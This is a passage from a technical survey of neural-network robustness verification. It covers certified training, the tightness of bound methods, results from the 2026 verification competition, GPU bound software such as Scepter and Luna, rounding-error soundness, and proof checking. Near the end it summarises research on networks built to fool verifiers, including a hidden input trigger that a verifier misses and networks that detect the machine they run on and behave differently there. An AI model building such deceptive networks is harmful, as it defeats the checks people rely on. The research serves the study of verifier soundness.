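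The next table compares these methods on the same four-layer architecture for CIFAR-10. The accuracies for COLT, which trains with zonotopes, and for IBP-R come from their original papers.

| Training | Accuracy, 2/255 | Certified | Tightness | Accuracy, 8/255 | Certified | Tightness |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Adversarial examples | 81.2% | – | 0.001 | 69.3% | – | 0.007 |
| COLT | 78.4% | 60.7% | 0.009 | 51.7% | 26.7% | 0.057 |
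| IBP-R | 78.2% | 62.0% | 0.033 | 51.4% | 27.9% | 0.124 |
| SABR | 75.6% | 57.7% | 0.182 | 48.2% | 31.2% | 0.950 |
| IBP | 63.0% | 51.3% | 0.803 | 42.2% | 31.0% | 0.977 |

Accuracy falls as tightness rises in both halves of the table. At 2/255, the final verifier certifies the most images on networks trained with IBP-R. IBP's boxes on these networks are about 30 times too wide, but the verifier uses much tighter bounds. At 8/255, it certifies the most images on networks trained with SABR and IBP.

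In SABR, tightness depends mainly on the size of the box that IBP receives during training, and much less on ε. On a seven-layer network at 2/255, shrinking this box improved both accuracy and certified accuracy until its radius was 0.4 times ε, where tightness fell below 0.5. IBP training had therefore made the network tighter than certification required, which lowered its accuracy.

### The price in accuracy

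All of these methods have settings that trade ordinary accuracy against certified accuracy. Kaulen, Shavit and Hoos (2026), in *Rethinking Evaluation Paradigms in IBP-based Certified Training*, argue that papers have compared methods unfairly by reporting only one setting for each. They searched automatically for each method's Pareto front, the settings at which neither accuracy can rise without the other falling. Most methods had better settings than their papers had reported. Recent progress measured by these fronts was smaller than earlier work had claimed, especially at larger radii. SABR was generally better where ordinary accuracy was high, and MTL-IBP where certified accuracy was high.

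The 2026 verification competition used six image classifiers that Kaulen trained with recent methods. Ladner and colleagues report results for 10,000 test images per network, with α,β-CROWN limited to 1,000 seconds per image. TinyImageNet contains photographs in 200 classes.

| Images and ε | Network | Accuracy | Certified | Timed out |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10, 2/255 | CNN-7 | 83.54% | 66.04% | 6.58% |
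| CIFAR-10, 2/255 | Wide CNN-7 | 85.37% | 60.28% | 14.33% |
| CIFAR-10, 8/255 | CNN-7 | 57.19% | 35.49% | 1.34% |
| CIFAR-10, 8/255 | Wide CNN-7 | 57.74% | 34.60% | 1.32% |
| TinyImageNet, 1/255 | CNN-7 | 41.21% | 27.81% | 2.36% |
| TinyImageNet, 1/255 | Wide CNN-7 | 41.89% | 28.35% | 4.01% |

At 8/255, the CNN-7 improved on Gowal and colleagues' 2018 result by 7.7 percentage points in accuracy and 3.5 points in certified accuracy. Its accuracy is still nearly 40 points below that of ordinary classifiers, and only about a third of the images are certified.

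Loose bounds at verification time explain little of this. Even if every image on which the verifier timed out were robust, certified accuracy at 8/255 would be only 36.83%. If the verifier settled all the other images, then the network classifies at least 20% of the test images correctly but misclassifies them after some change within 8/255.

At 2/255, the verifier's limits matter more. The wide network has higher accuracy but lower certified accuracy, and more than twice as many timeouts. Counting the timeouts as robust would give 74.61% for the wide network and 72.62% for the ordinary one, so the results do not show which is more robust.

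## Which method is tighter, and at what cost?

One method is at least as tight as another if its bounds are never looser, for any network and input region. Few pairs of methods meet this standard. Most proofs compare two methods on a single neuron, so they assume that both start from the same pre-activation bounds l and u.

### Orderings with shared hidden bounds

When two methods use the same l and u for every neuron, the one whose relaxation lies inside the other's is at least as tight, provided it finds the exact optimum over its relaxation. The triangle lies inside IBP's box, inside DeepZ's parallelogram, and between CROWN's two lines for every slope α, so a triangle linear program is at least as tight as all three. A joint relaxation of several neurons keeps the triangle's inequalities and adds others, so it is at least as tight as the triangle program.

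Neither DeepZ nor back-substitution is always tighter. *SoK*, a survey and benchmark of certified robustness (Li, Xie and Li, 2020), states that zonotopes are looser than methods such as CROWN and DeepPoly when both use the same hidden bounds. This holds if the verifier can choose α freely, because DeepZ's parallelogram is the region between CROWN's lines when α = u/(u − l). It does not always hold if a rule restricts α to 0 or 1. In the small network, the area rule's lower bound on y rises from −2 to 0 when both hidden neurons get a slightly negative bias, while DeepZ's stays near −1.

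IBP and DeepZ are incomparable too, since IBP bounds y by [0, 4] and DeepZ by [−1, 3]. IBP and CROWN's area rule are also incomparable. But back-substitution with α = 0 at every unstable neuron is never looser than IBP, provided it computes l and u in the same way. Each neuron's region then lies inside IBP's box, and back-substitution lets terms cancel.

The semidefinite relaxation can be looser than the triangle relaxation on one neuron and tighter on two, so neither is always tighter. Li and colleagues rank semidefinite programs between triangle programs and multi-neuron relaxations, based on published experiments, not a theorem. They rank Lipschitz bounds last because of results on boxes. But on the disc, the product of layer norms, which is a Lipschitz bound, gave the exact bound on y and CROWN did not.

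### When each method computes its own hidden bounds

A narrower interval [l, u] always gives a smaller triangle, so tightening the hidden bounds cannot loosen a triangle program. This is why Salman and colleagues' full procedure is the tightest neuron-by-neuron method.

Fixed rules for choosing lines can give looser bounds from tighter intervals. Suppose one analysis puts z in [−2, 2.1] and a tighter one puts it in [−2, 1.9], and we want a lower bound on ReLU(z) − z, whose exact minimum is 0. With the first interval, the area rule sets α = 1 and gives 0. With the second, it sets α = 0 and gives −1.9. DeepZ can lose precision in the same way. Narrowing [−2, 2] to [−2, 1] lowers its slope from 1/2 to 1/3 and its lower bound on ReLU(z) − z/2 from 0 to −1/6.

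A method that is tighter on every hidden neuron can therefore still be looser on the output. A triangle program can also give a looser output bound than back-substitution if it starts from looser hidden bounds, as it did in the small network with an extra neuron when back-substitution used tuned slopes.

### What each method costs

The table is for networks with n inputs and L hidden layers of n neurons each, all unstable. Memory excludes the network's weights. The last column gives the results for the small network on the square.

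| Method | Time | Memory | Region it suits | Bounds on y |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Product of layer norms | L·n² | n | ball | [−4, 4] |
| IBP | L·n² | n | box | [0, 4] |
| DeepZ | L²·n³ | L·n² | box | [−1, 3] |
| CROWN | L²·n³ | n² + L·n | box | [−2, 3] |
| Triangle programs for every neuron | 2·L·n linear programs | L·n² | box | [0, 3] |
| Semidefinite program, interior-point solver | (L·n)⁶ | (L·n)⁴ | ball or box | [0, 2.41] |
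| Joint relaxation of neuron pairs | linear programs, plus 8 bounds and up to 4 pieces per pair | L·n², plus constraints for each pair | box | [0, 2] |
| Exact case analysis | up to 2^(L·n) linear programs | L·n² | box | [0, 2] |

Compared with DeepZ and CROWN, the extra time for the linear programs improves only the lower bound here.

Li and colleagues list a complexity of L·n³ for zonotopes and linear bounds, which is a factor of L lower than the one in the table. Their complexity fits forward mode, but it leaves out the growth of a zonotope's generator matrix and the repeated passes of full back-substitution.

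These growth rates lead to very different running times. For a typical CIFAR-10 network, Li and colleagues estimate that solving a full set of triangle programs takes several hours to several days per image, while IBP needs only about two forward passes.

### Fourteen networks and a limit of 60 seconds

Li and colleagues ran verifiers on seven CIFAR-10 architectures with 50 to about 200,000 neurons. They trained each architecture once on adversarial examples and once with CROWN-IBP. They gave each verifier 60 seconds per image on 100 test images at ε = 8/255 and counted timeouts as failures. The table shows certified accuracy on five of the fourteen networks. Network A is the smallest fully connected network, and network D is the largest convolutional one.

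| Method | Fully connected A, adversarial | Fully connected B, CROWN-IBP | Convolutional A, CROWN-IBP | Convolutional B, CROWN-IBP | Convolutional D, CROWN-IBP |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| IBP | 0% | 25% | 34% | 35% | 28% |
| CROWN with IBP hidden bounds | 9% | 22% | 34% | 31% | 25% |
| CROWN | 15% | 20% | 33% | 20% | 0% |
| Triangle programs | 15% | 25% | 0% | 0% | 0% |
| k-ReLU | 15% | 23% | 32% | 0% | 0% |
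| Mixed-integer solver | 19% | 25% | 34% | 36% | 0% |
| Not broken by an attack | 22% | 26% | 34% | 39% | 31% |

On the first network, the results match the theory. IBP certifies no images, CROWN certifies as many as the triangle programs, and the exact solver certifies four more than either.

On the second network, IBP certifies five more images than CROWN. The time limit probably didn't cause this difference, because the much slower triangle programs also certified 25%. CROWN's bounds must be looser than IBP's on some of these images, which is plausible because the network was trained with IBP.

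The triangle programs are provably at least as tight as IBP, but they certified nothing on the three convolutional networks, so they must have failed to finish. Two semidefinite verifiers also certified 0% on all fourteen networks, which Li and colleagues attribute to the verifiers' running time. The product of layer norms also scored 0%, but it is fast to compute, so its bounds must have been too loose.

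Each percentage point represents one image, so small differences mean little. The benchmark also leaves out tuned slopes, which the strongest current verifiers rely on.

### The 2026 competition

The competition that Ladner and colleagues describe is a newer comparison on common networks. Its regular track had 24 benchmarks with 3,373 properties, each with its own time limit. A tool earned 10 points for each proof or counterexample and lost 150 for a wrong answer. If tools disagreed, the one claiming a violation had to supply a valid counterexample. The organizers then weighted the benchmarks equally by rescaling the points so that the best tool on each got 100, for a maximum total of 2,400.

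Teams chose among equally priced cloud machines, some with a GPU and one with 64 CPU cores instead. The table shows seven of the thirteen tools that took part.

| Tool | Main technique | Score | Properties proved | Counterexamples |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| α,β-CROWN | tuned linear bounds, branch and bound | 2,344.0 | 1,982 | 1,182 |
| Vibecheck | linear bounds, zonotopes, star sets, branch and bound | 2,278.6 | 1,947 | 1,161 |
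| PyRAT | zonotopes, branch and bound | 1,813.6 | 1,586 | 1,093 |
| NeuralSAT | case splitting as in logic solvers, with abstraction | 1,725.5 | 1,639 | 998 |
| NNV | star sets | 1,149.5 | 1,028 | 963 |
| CORA | zonotopes, input and neuron splitting | 1,055.5 | 878 | 898 |
| SuperSimple | tuned linear bounds, no splitting | 665.3 | 544 | 1,007 |

α,β-CROWN won, as it had in 2025. That year's regular track was smaller, with 16 benchmarks, as Kaulen, Ladner and colleagues (2025) report in *The 6th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2025)*. NeuralSAT proved more properties than PyRAT but scored lower, partly because of penalties.

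SuperSimple, a baseline entered by Konstantin Kaulen, shows what plain bounds can achieve. It runs an attack, then CROWN, then α-CROWN, and returns "unknown" if none of them settles the property. It found 85% as many counterexamples as α,β-CROWN but only 27% as many proofs, and its results varied widely between benchmarks.

| Benchmark | SuperSimple proved | α,β-CROWN proved |
|---|---|---|
| Malware classifiers | 120 | 121 |
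| Fully connected image classifiers | 21 | 25 |
| Sentence classifier | 161 | 418 |
| Aircraft collision avoidance | 54 | 139 |
| Approximations of neural controllers | 14 | 59 |
| Photographs in 100 classes | 0 | 127 |
| Photographs in 200 classes | 0 | 139 |

On the malware benchmark, SuperSimple settled 149 of 150 properties, so that benchmark hardly distinguishes good verifiers from simple ones. Kaulen built the tool partly to detect such benchmarks.

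The gap in total proofs overstates the value of branching, partly because Ladner and colleagues count SuperSimple on 17 benchmarks and α,β-CROWN on all 24. SuperSimple has listed results on only 16 benchmarks, where α,β-CROWN proved 1,607 properties. Counting only those 16 raises SuperSimple's share from 27% to 34%.

SuperSimple also ran on the machine without a graphics processor. This may explain the zeros on the two photograph benchmarks, where the time limit averaged about 100 seconds per property. SuperSimple could run the 100-class networks, since it found 33 counterexamples there, as many as α,β-CROWN. The results do not show whether its bounds were too slow to compute or too loose.

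The organizers marked 14 of SuperSimple's answers as incorrect, all on a benchmark of networks that encode logic puzzles. Answers can also be marked incorrect for missing counterexamples, so this does not show that SuperSimple's bounds were unsound. The penalties reduced its score on that benchmark from 65 to 0, but it would have come ninth even without them.

### Why a looser bound can win

The running time of branch and bound is the number of pieces multiplied by the time per piece. A tighter bound saves time only if it reduces the number of pieces by a larger factor than it increases the time per piece.

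On Zhou and colleagues' neural-controller benchmark, complete clipping took about 20 times as long per subproblem but needed 27 times fewer subproblems, which more than made up for the extra time. On the computer-systems benchmark, it took almost 4 times as long per subproblem and only halved their number, which was not enough to make up for it.

Each level of splitting can double the number of pieces, so a bound that takes 1,000 times as long to compute has to save about ten levels of splitting to match the faster bound's total time. Its advantage in tightness also shrinks as the pieces get smaller. Once every neuron is stable on a box of inputs, back-substitution gives the exact range, so a linear program can't improve on it.

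A bound can be too loose for this strategy, though. IBP's dependency error remains even when every neuron is stable, and it shrinks only as fast as the pieces do. Halving the width of every input interval takes 2^d pieces for d inputs. That is 32 pieces for the collision-avoidance networks, which have 5 inputs, and about a billion for the sentence classifier, which has 30.

Agate, an early-stage tool that combines IBP with input splitting, proved 85 of the collision-avoidance properties, compared with SuperSimple's 54, although SuperSimple's bounds are usually much tighter. Agate had a graphics processor, so splitting may not account for the whole difference. On the sentence classifier, Agate proved 162 properties and SuperSimple proved 161, both far fewer than α,β-CROWN's 418. Agate proved no properties on the image-classifier benchmarks it entered.

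## What software computes these bounds, and can its answers be trusted?

A certificate's validity depends on the arithmetic of the program that computes it as well as on the mathematics of the bound. Most leading verifiers run on graphics processors, which make back-substitution fast enough for large networks but make rounding errors harder to control.

### Why back-substitution suits graphics processors

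Back-substitution needs one backward pass for each neuron it bounds. Software runs these passes together by stacking their starting rows into a matrix A. Each step back through a linear layer is then a single matrix product, and each ReLU step handles the positive and negative entries of A separately. A GPU can do this for thousands of rows in parallel.

In the small network, the rows (1, 1) and (1, −1) represent the outputs h1 + h2 and h1 − h2. For upper bounds, positive entries are multiplied by the slope 1/2 and negative entries by α = 0, which gives (1/2, 1/2) and (1/2, 0). Multiplying these rows by the first layer's weights gives (1, 0) and (1/2, 1/2). One pass yields both upper bounds, x1 + 2 and (x1 + x2)/2 + 1. A third dimension of the array can hold several images, or the subproblems of branch and bound.

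Memory runs out because A has a row for every neuron to bound and a column for every neuron in the layer the pass has reached. VGG-16, an image classifier with 13.6 million neurons, has 3.2 million neurons in each of its first two convolutional layers. A full matrix between them would hold 10^13 numbers, or 41 terabytes at 32 bits each. But each neuron in the second layer depends on only 3 × 3 × 64 = 576 neurons in the first, and storing only those entries takes 7.4 gigabytes. A convolution also applies the same weights at every position, so this one has only 36,864 distinct weights.

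Back-substitution soon loses a convolution's shared weights because each ReLU has its own slope, so rows that started with the same weights end up with different ones. For a 32-by-32 grid of positions, storing these rows separately takes 1,024 times as much memory. Each row's nonzero weights still fall within a window, but the window widens with each convolution, and a fully connected layer has no windows. Software can save memory by bounding only the neurons that interval bounds do not show to be stable. It can also process the rows in groups, keeping the final bounds for each neuron and discarding the group's matrix.

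### From ERAN to Luna

Researchers at ETH Zurich released ERAN in 2018. It runs DeepZ and DeepPoly on CPUs. Christoph Müller and colleagues published GPUPoly in 2021. It runs DeepPoly on GPUs and stores coefficients only for the earlier neurons that each neuron depends on. The Python library auto_LiRPA implements Xu and colleagues' algorithm for general computation graphs and stores convolutional coefficients as small patches. α,β-CROWN, NeuralSAT and SuperSimple use auto_LiRPA to compute their bounds.

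Writing GPU code for every new abstract domain takes a lot of work. Avaljot Singh and colleagues introduced a language called ConstraintFlow in 2024, in which a researcher describes only what the domain stores for one neuron and the rule for each operation. Neuton, from the same group, translates this description into operations on whole layers.

Python libraries are awkward to call from verifiers written in other languages. In *The Luna Bound Propagator for Formal Analysis of Neural Networks*, LeCates and Wu (2026) present Luna, the first C++ implementation of α-CROWN. They compared it with auto_LiRPA on 1,147 problems from the 2025 competition, using 40 processor cores, no GPU and a limit of 300 seconds per problem. Luna finished 1,117 problems and auto_LiRPA 1,030. auto_LiRPA averaged at least 5.1 seconds per problem on every benchmark, while Luna took half a second on the easiest ones,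 so start-up time probably explains much of the difference on those benchmarks.

Both tools ran the same algorithm with the same number of gradient steps, but their bounds differed. Luna's output intervals were narrower on five of the eleven benchmarks, by up to about 10%, and slightly wider on two. LeCates and Wu attribute Luna's performance partly to how often it concretizes and how it handles each operation.

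### Specializing the analysis to one architecture

During back-substitution, a general program repeatedly works out which blocks of coefficients to multiply and how wide the resulting windows are. This work runs on the CPU, and the GPU often has to wait for it. The window sizes depend only on the architecture, so they are the same for every image. Scepter, the framework that Singh and colleagues introduced in 2026, does this work once. It runs the analysis on matrices that have a shape but no numbers, records every numerical operation the GPU would have to do, and turns the record into a program that it can reuse for new weights and input regions.

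DeepPoly's main loop uses nonzero coefficients to choose which neurons to replace next, but the coefficients' values are unknown until the arithmetic runs. Scepter instead replaces every neuron that the network's connections allow. The extra neurons have coefficient 0, so replacing them doesn't change the bounds.

The next table shows how many times faster Scepter ran DeepPoly than other GPU implementations did. Each figure is a geometric mean over the networks that both systems finished.

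| Compared with | Under 10,000 neurons | 10,000 to 100,000 | 100,000 to 1 million |
|---|---|---|---|
| auto_LiRPA | 8.5 | 2.9 | 2.0 |
| GPUPoly | 6.0 | 6.6 | 9.3 |
| Neuton | 32.0 | 25.8 | 30.7 |

Over all network sizes combined, Scepter was 5.7 times as fast as auto_LiRPA and 6.6 times as fast as GPUPoly. The 5.7 figure depends heavily on the 28 smallest networks, and on the largest Scepter was only twice as fast as auto_LiRPA. Its memory use was also lower, with auto_LiRPA using 1.4 times as much.

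Scepter completed DeepPoly on ResNet50, which has 2.94 million neurons, and on VGG-16. No other DeepPoly implementation finished either network within 1,000 seconds on a GPU with 80 gigabytes of memory, and the largest network any of them finished had about 968,000 neurons. α,β-CROWN ran out of memory on ResNet50 and out of time on VGG-16. auto_LiRPA did finish VGG-16 when it used interval bounds for the hidden neurons, taking 3.0 seconds against Scepter's 2.4. Scepter's advance is therefore that it can run the full set of backward passes on networks this large.

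A completed run may still produce bounds too loose to prove anything. Singh and colleagues write that Scepter "certifies both" networks, but their evaluation compares systems by network size, time and memory, not by how many images each proves robust. The input regions were also tiny, with each pixel allowed to change by up to 0.000075 on VGG-16 and 0.00004 on ResNet50. Neighbouring levels in an ordinary image file are 0.0039 apart on a scale from 0 to 1, so each region contains only one image that such a file can store.

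Scepter's speed led to more proofs on a much smaller network, which has 275 parameters and six inputs and combines a quadrotor controller with a test of its stability. Singh and colleagues split the input region into pieces and bounded each one with DeepPoly, using either Scepter or auto_LiRPA. The procedure proved all 80 properties with Scepter, each within 19 seconds, and 12 with auto_LiRPA within the 25-second limit. Scepter processed a median of 6.27 million pieces per second, about five times as many as auto_LiRPA. On a second set of 36 control problems, Scepter solved 33 and auto_LiRPA solved 32.

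### Rounding errors in the verifier

The soundness proofs for all these methods assume exact arithmetic, as does the proof that Scepter computes the same bounds as the general program. Software usually stores numbers in 32 bits, which gives about seven significant digits, and rounds the result of every operation.

Suppose a neuron has l = −2 and u = 1, so its upper line is (z + 2)/3. At z = 1 the line should meet the graph at height 1. A computer that kept only two decimals would store the slope as 0.33 and get a height of 0.99. That is below the neuron's true output, so the bound would be unsound. Using 32-bit arithmetic makes the error much smaller but does not remove it.

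Outward rounding solves this by rounding every lower bound down and every upper bound up. In the example, the slope becomes 0.34 and the line lies above the graph. The bounds widen slightly at each operation. The program also has to control the direction of every rounding, but fast matrix routines on GPUs usually round to the nearest number. α,β-CROWN can run in 64-bit arithmetic, which makes the errors smaller but doesn't bound them. PyRAT protects against rounding errors only in its CPU mode.

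Errors of this size rarely matter when a property holds by a wide margin. A joint relaxation of the small network's two ReLUs gives y ≤ 2, and a rounding error near 0.0000001 cannot push this bound above 2.5. Rounding matters when a bound barely proves a property, or when large numbers cancel.

In 2020, Kai Jia and Martin Rinard searched for false robustness certificates. They adjusted the brightness of an image until a complete verifier only just certified the classifier as robust around it, then looked for a nearby image that changed the prediction. They found such images, so the certificates were false. They also constructed networks on which an incomplete verifier gives wrong results.

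*Fooling a Complete Neural Network Verifier* (2021), by Dániel Zombori and colleagues, uses cancellation to build networks whose real robustness differs radically from what a complete verifier computes. It also shows how to add a hidden trigger to any network, so that a chosen pattern in the input changes the network's answer and the verifier misses the trigger. A very small random change to the weights defeats this attack because it spoils the cancellation, but Zombori and colleagues expected other numerical attacks to be possible.

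### Rounding errors in the network

A verifier that correctly accounts for its own rounding can still prove a bound that the deployed network violates, because the network rounds too. Suppose one neuron adds 16,777,216 to an input x between 0 and 1, and a later neuron subtracts the same number. In exact arithmetic the result is x. In 32-bit floating point, the next number after 16,777,216 is 16,777,218, so the sum rounds to 16,777,216 and the result is always 0. A verifier can correctly prove that the exact result is at least 0.5 whenever x is, while the deployed network returns 0.

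The order of operations also matters. In single precision, the sum of 16,777,216, −16,777,216 and 1 is 1 if the first two numbers are added first, but 0 if the first and third are. A verifier that uses the first order gets exactly 1, even with outward rounding, because no step needs rounding. If the network runs on a machine that uses the second order, its output is 0, which lies outside the verifier's interval.

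In *No Soundness in the Real World* (2025), Attila Szász, Balázs Bánhelyi and Márk Jelasity distinguish two kinds of soundness. A verifier is theoretically sound if its bounds contain the network's exact output, and practically sound if they contain the output of the deployed network, whose order of operations can vary from run to run. They prove that interval analysis with rounding control can be theoretically sound without being practically sound. Every verifier they tested was vulnerable to networks they built to detect features of the machine they run on, such as the order and precision of its operations, and behave differently there.

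These attacks require someone to design the weights, so they do not show how often ordinary training produces such a network. But they matter when the person supplying the network has a reason to deceive the person verifying it. Jia and Rinard's image search does not require specially designed weights, since it worked on a network that had already been trained.

### Testing verifiers with known answers

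Rounding also makes it hard to decide whether a verifier has given a wrong answer. Earlier competitions allowed a small tolerance when they checked counterexamples. In the small network, y is at most 2 for every input in the region. With a tolerance on the inputs, however, someone could submit x1 = 1.00005 and x2 = 0 as a counterexample, since this point lies just outside the region and gives y = 2.0001. Ladner and colleagues point out that two contradictory answers could then both count as correct.

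In 2026, the organizers required a counterexample's input to satisfy the specification exactly, and they ran the network on it with one fixed version of the software. If the output missed a violation by at most 0.0001, the counterexample still counted in favour of the tool that found it but did not count against a tool that proved the property. Two tools could therefore contradict each other without either being penalized. The reference run also rounds, so a counterexample may be valid in that run while a proof of the same property is valid in exact arithmetic.

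False proofs are harder to catch than false counterexamples. The organizers usually do not know the right answer in advance, so a claimed proof counts as correct and receives no penalty unless another tool finds a valid counterexample. SobolBox, for example, reports some properties as proved after sampling and optimizing over the region, and its developer describes these answers as "high-confidence but unsound".

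Benchmarks with known answers avoid this problem. One is SAT ReLU, on which the organizers marked 14 of SuperSimple's answers as incorrect. It encodes 50 satisfiable logical formulas and 50 unsatisfiable ones. A clause such as "x1 or x2 or not x3" can become the neuron ReLU(x3 − x1 − x2), which for inputs of 0 and 1 is positive only if the clause is false. For each variable, ReLU(x) − ReLU(2x − 1) is 0 at x = 0 and x = 1 and positive in between, so requiring it to be 0 excludes fractional values. A verifier that reports that a satisfiable formula has no solution must have a bug.

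SoundnessBench tests image-sized inputs instead. It contains 60 properties on two networks, and in some of these its designers planted counterexamples that standard attacks struggle to find. A tool that reports a property with a planted counterexample as proved is wrong, even if no competitor finds the counterexample. The α,β-CROWN team designed this benchmark, which is one of the main soundness tests in a competition the team enters.

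Developers can also test their own bounds. ACT, another entrant, runs the network on sampled inputs and checks that every neuron's value lies inside its computed bounds. Any value outside them reveals an error. A correct implementation could fail one of Luna's tests, which checks that CROWN's bounds are strictly tighter than IBP's. On the small network, CROWN's area rule gives a lower bound of −2, which is looser than IBP's 0.

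Testing is the main evidence that the answers of vibecheck, which came second in 2026, are correct. Stanley Bak's group at Stony Brook University created it over two months with Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent, mostly running Opus 4.8. It combines methods from existing human-written tools with a new branch-and-bound solver for GPUs. Its result shows that an AI system can write a competitive verifier, but a high score does not prove that the code is sound.

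### Proofs that another program can check

Anyone can check a counterexample by running the network on it. When a property holds, a verifier can write out a proof that a small independent program checks. If a bug in the verifier makes the proof invalid, the checker rejects it, so users need to trust only the checker.

A bound from back-substitution can be checked with little evidence. Given the slopes used for the output and for every hidden bound, a checker can repeat the backward passes in exact fractions, without the gradient search that found the slopes. Branch and bound needs this evidence for every piece into which it splits the problem.

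The verifier Marabou already produces proofs as a tree that follows its case splits. *Abstraction-Based Proof Production in Formal Verification of Neural Networks* (Elboher, Isac and colleagues, 2025) explains that this is slow because the tree can grow exponentially with the number of neurons and because Marabou has to switch off optimizations that its proof format does not cover.

Elboher and colleagues propose proving the property on a smaller network first. The verifier CORA can merge neurons with similar bounds and replace their contribution to the next layer with an interval. In the small example network, h1 and h2 both lie in [0, 2], so merging them replaces y with the interval [0, 4]. Proving that y is at most 4.5 then needs no hidden neurons, but proving that y is at most 2.5 requires undoing the merge. The full proof shows that the property holds for the smaller network and that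 the smaller network's output set contains every output of the original. To save time, the method writes a proof only after an ordinary verifier has succeeded on the smaller network. Elboher and colleagues describe this as work in progress and leave its evaluation for later.

A proof checker could also make rounding errors. In 2023, Remi Desmartin and colleagues presented a checker for Marabou's proofs that uses exact arithmetic. They wrote it in Imandra, which also lets them prove that the checker is correct.

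Another remedy is to prove the certifying program correct once, so that individual answers need no separate proof. Athavale and colleagues' check in Isabelle covers the mathematics of their method but not the code that runs. In 2025, James Tobler, Hira Taqdees Syeda and Toby Murray used Dafny, a programming language with a built-in proof checker, to verify the code of a certifier based on Lipschitz constants. They found that earlier certifiers of this kind were unsound in ways an attacker could exploit. Some estimated each layer's norm by power iteration, which approaches the true norm from below, and an underestimated norm makes the certified radius too large.
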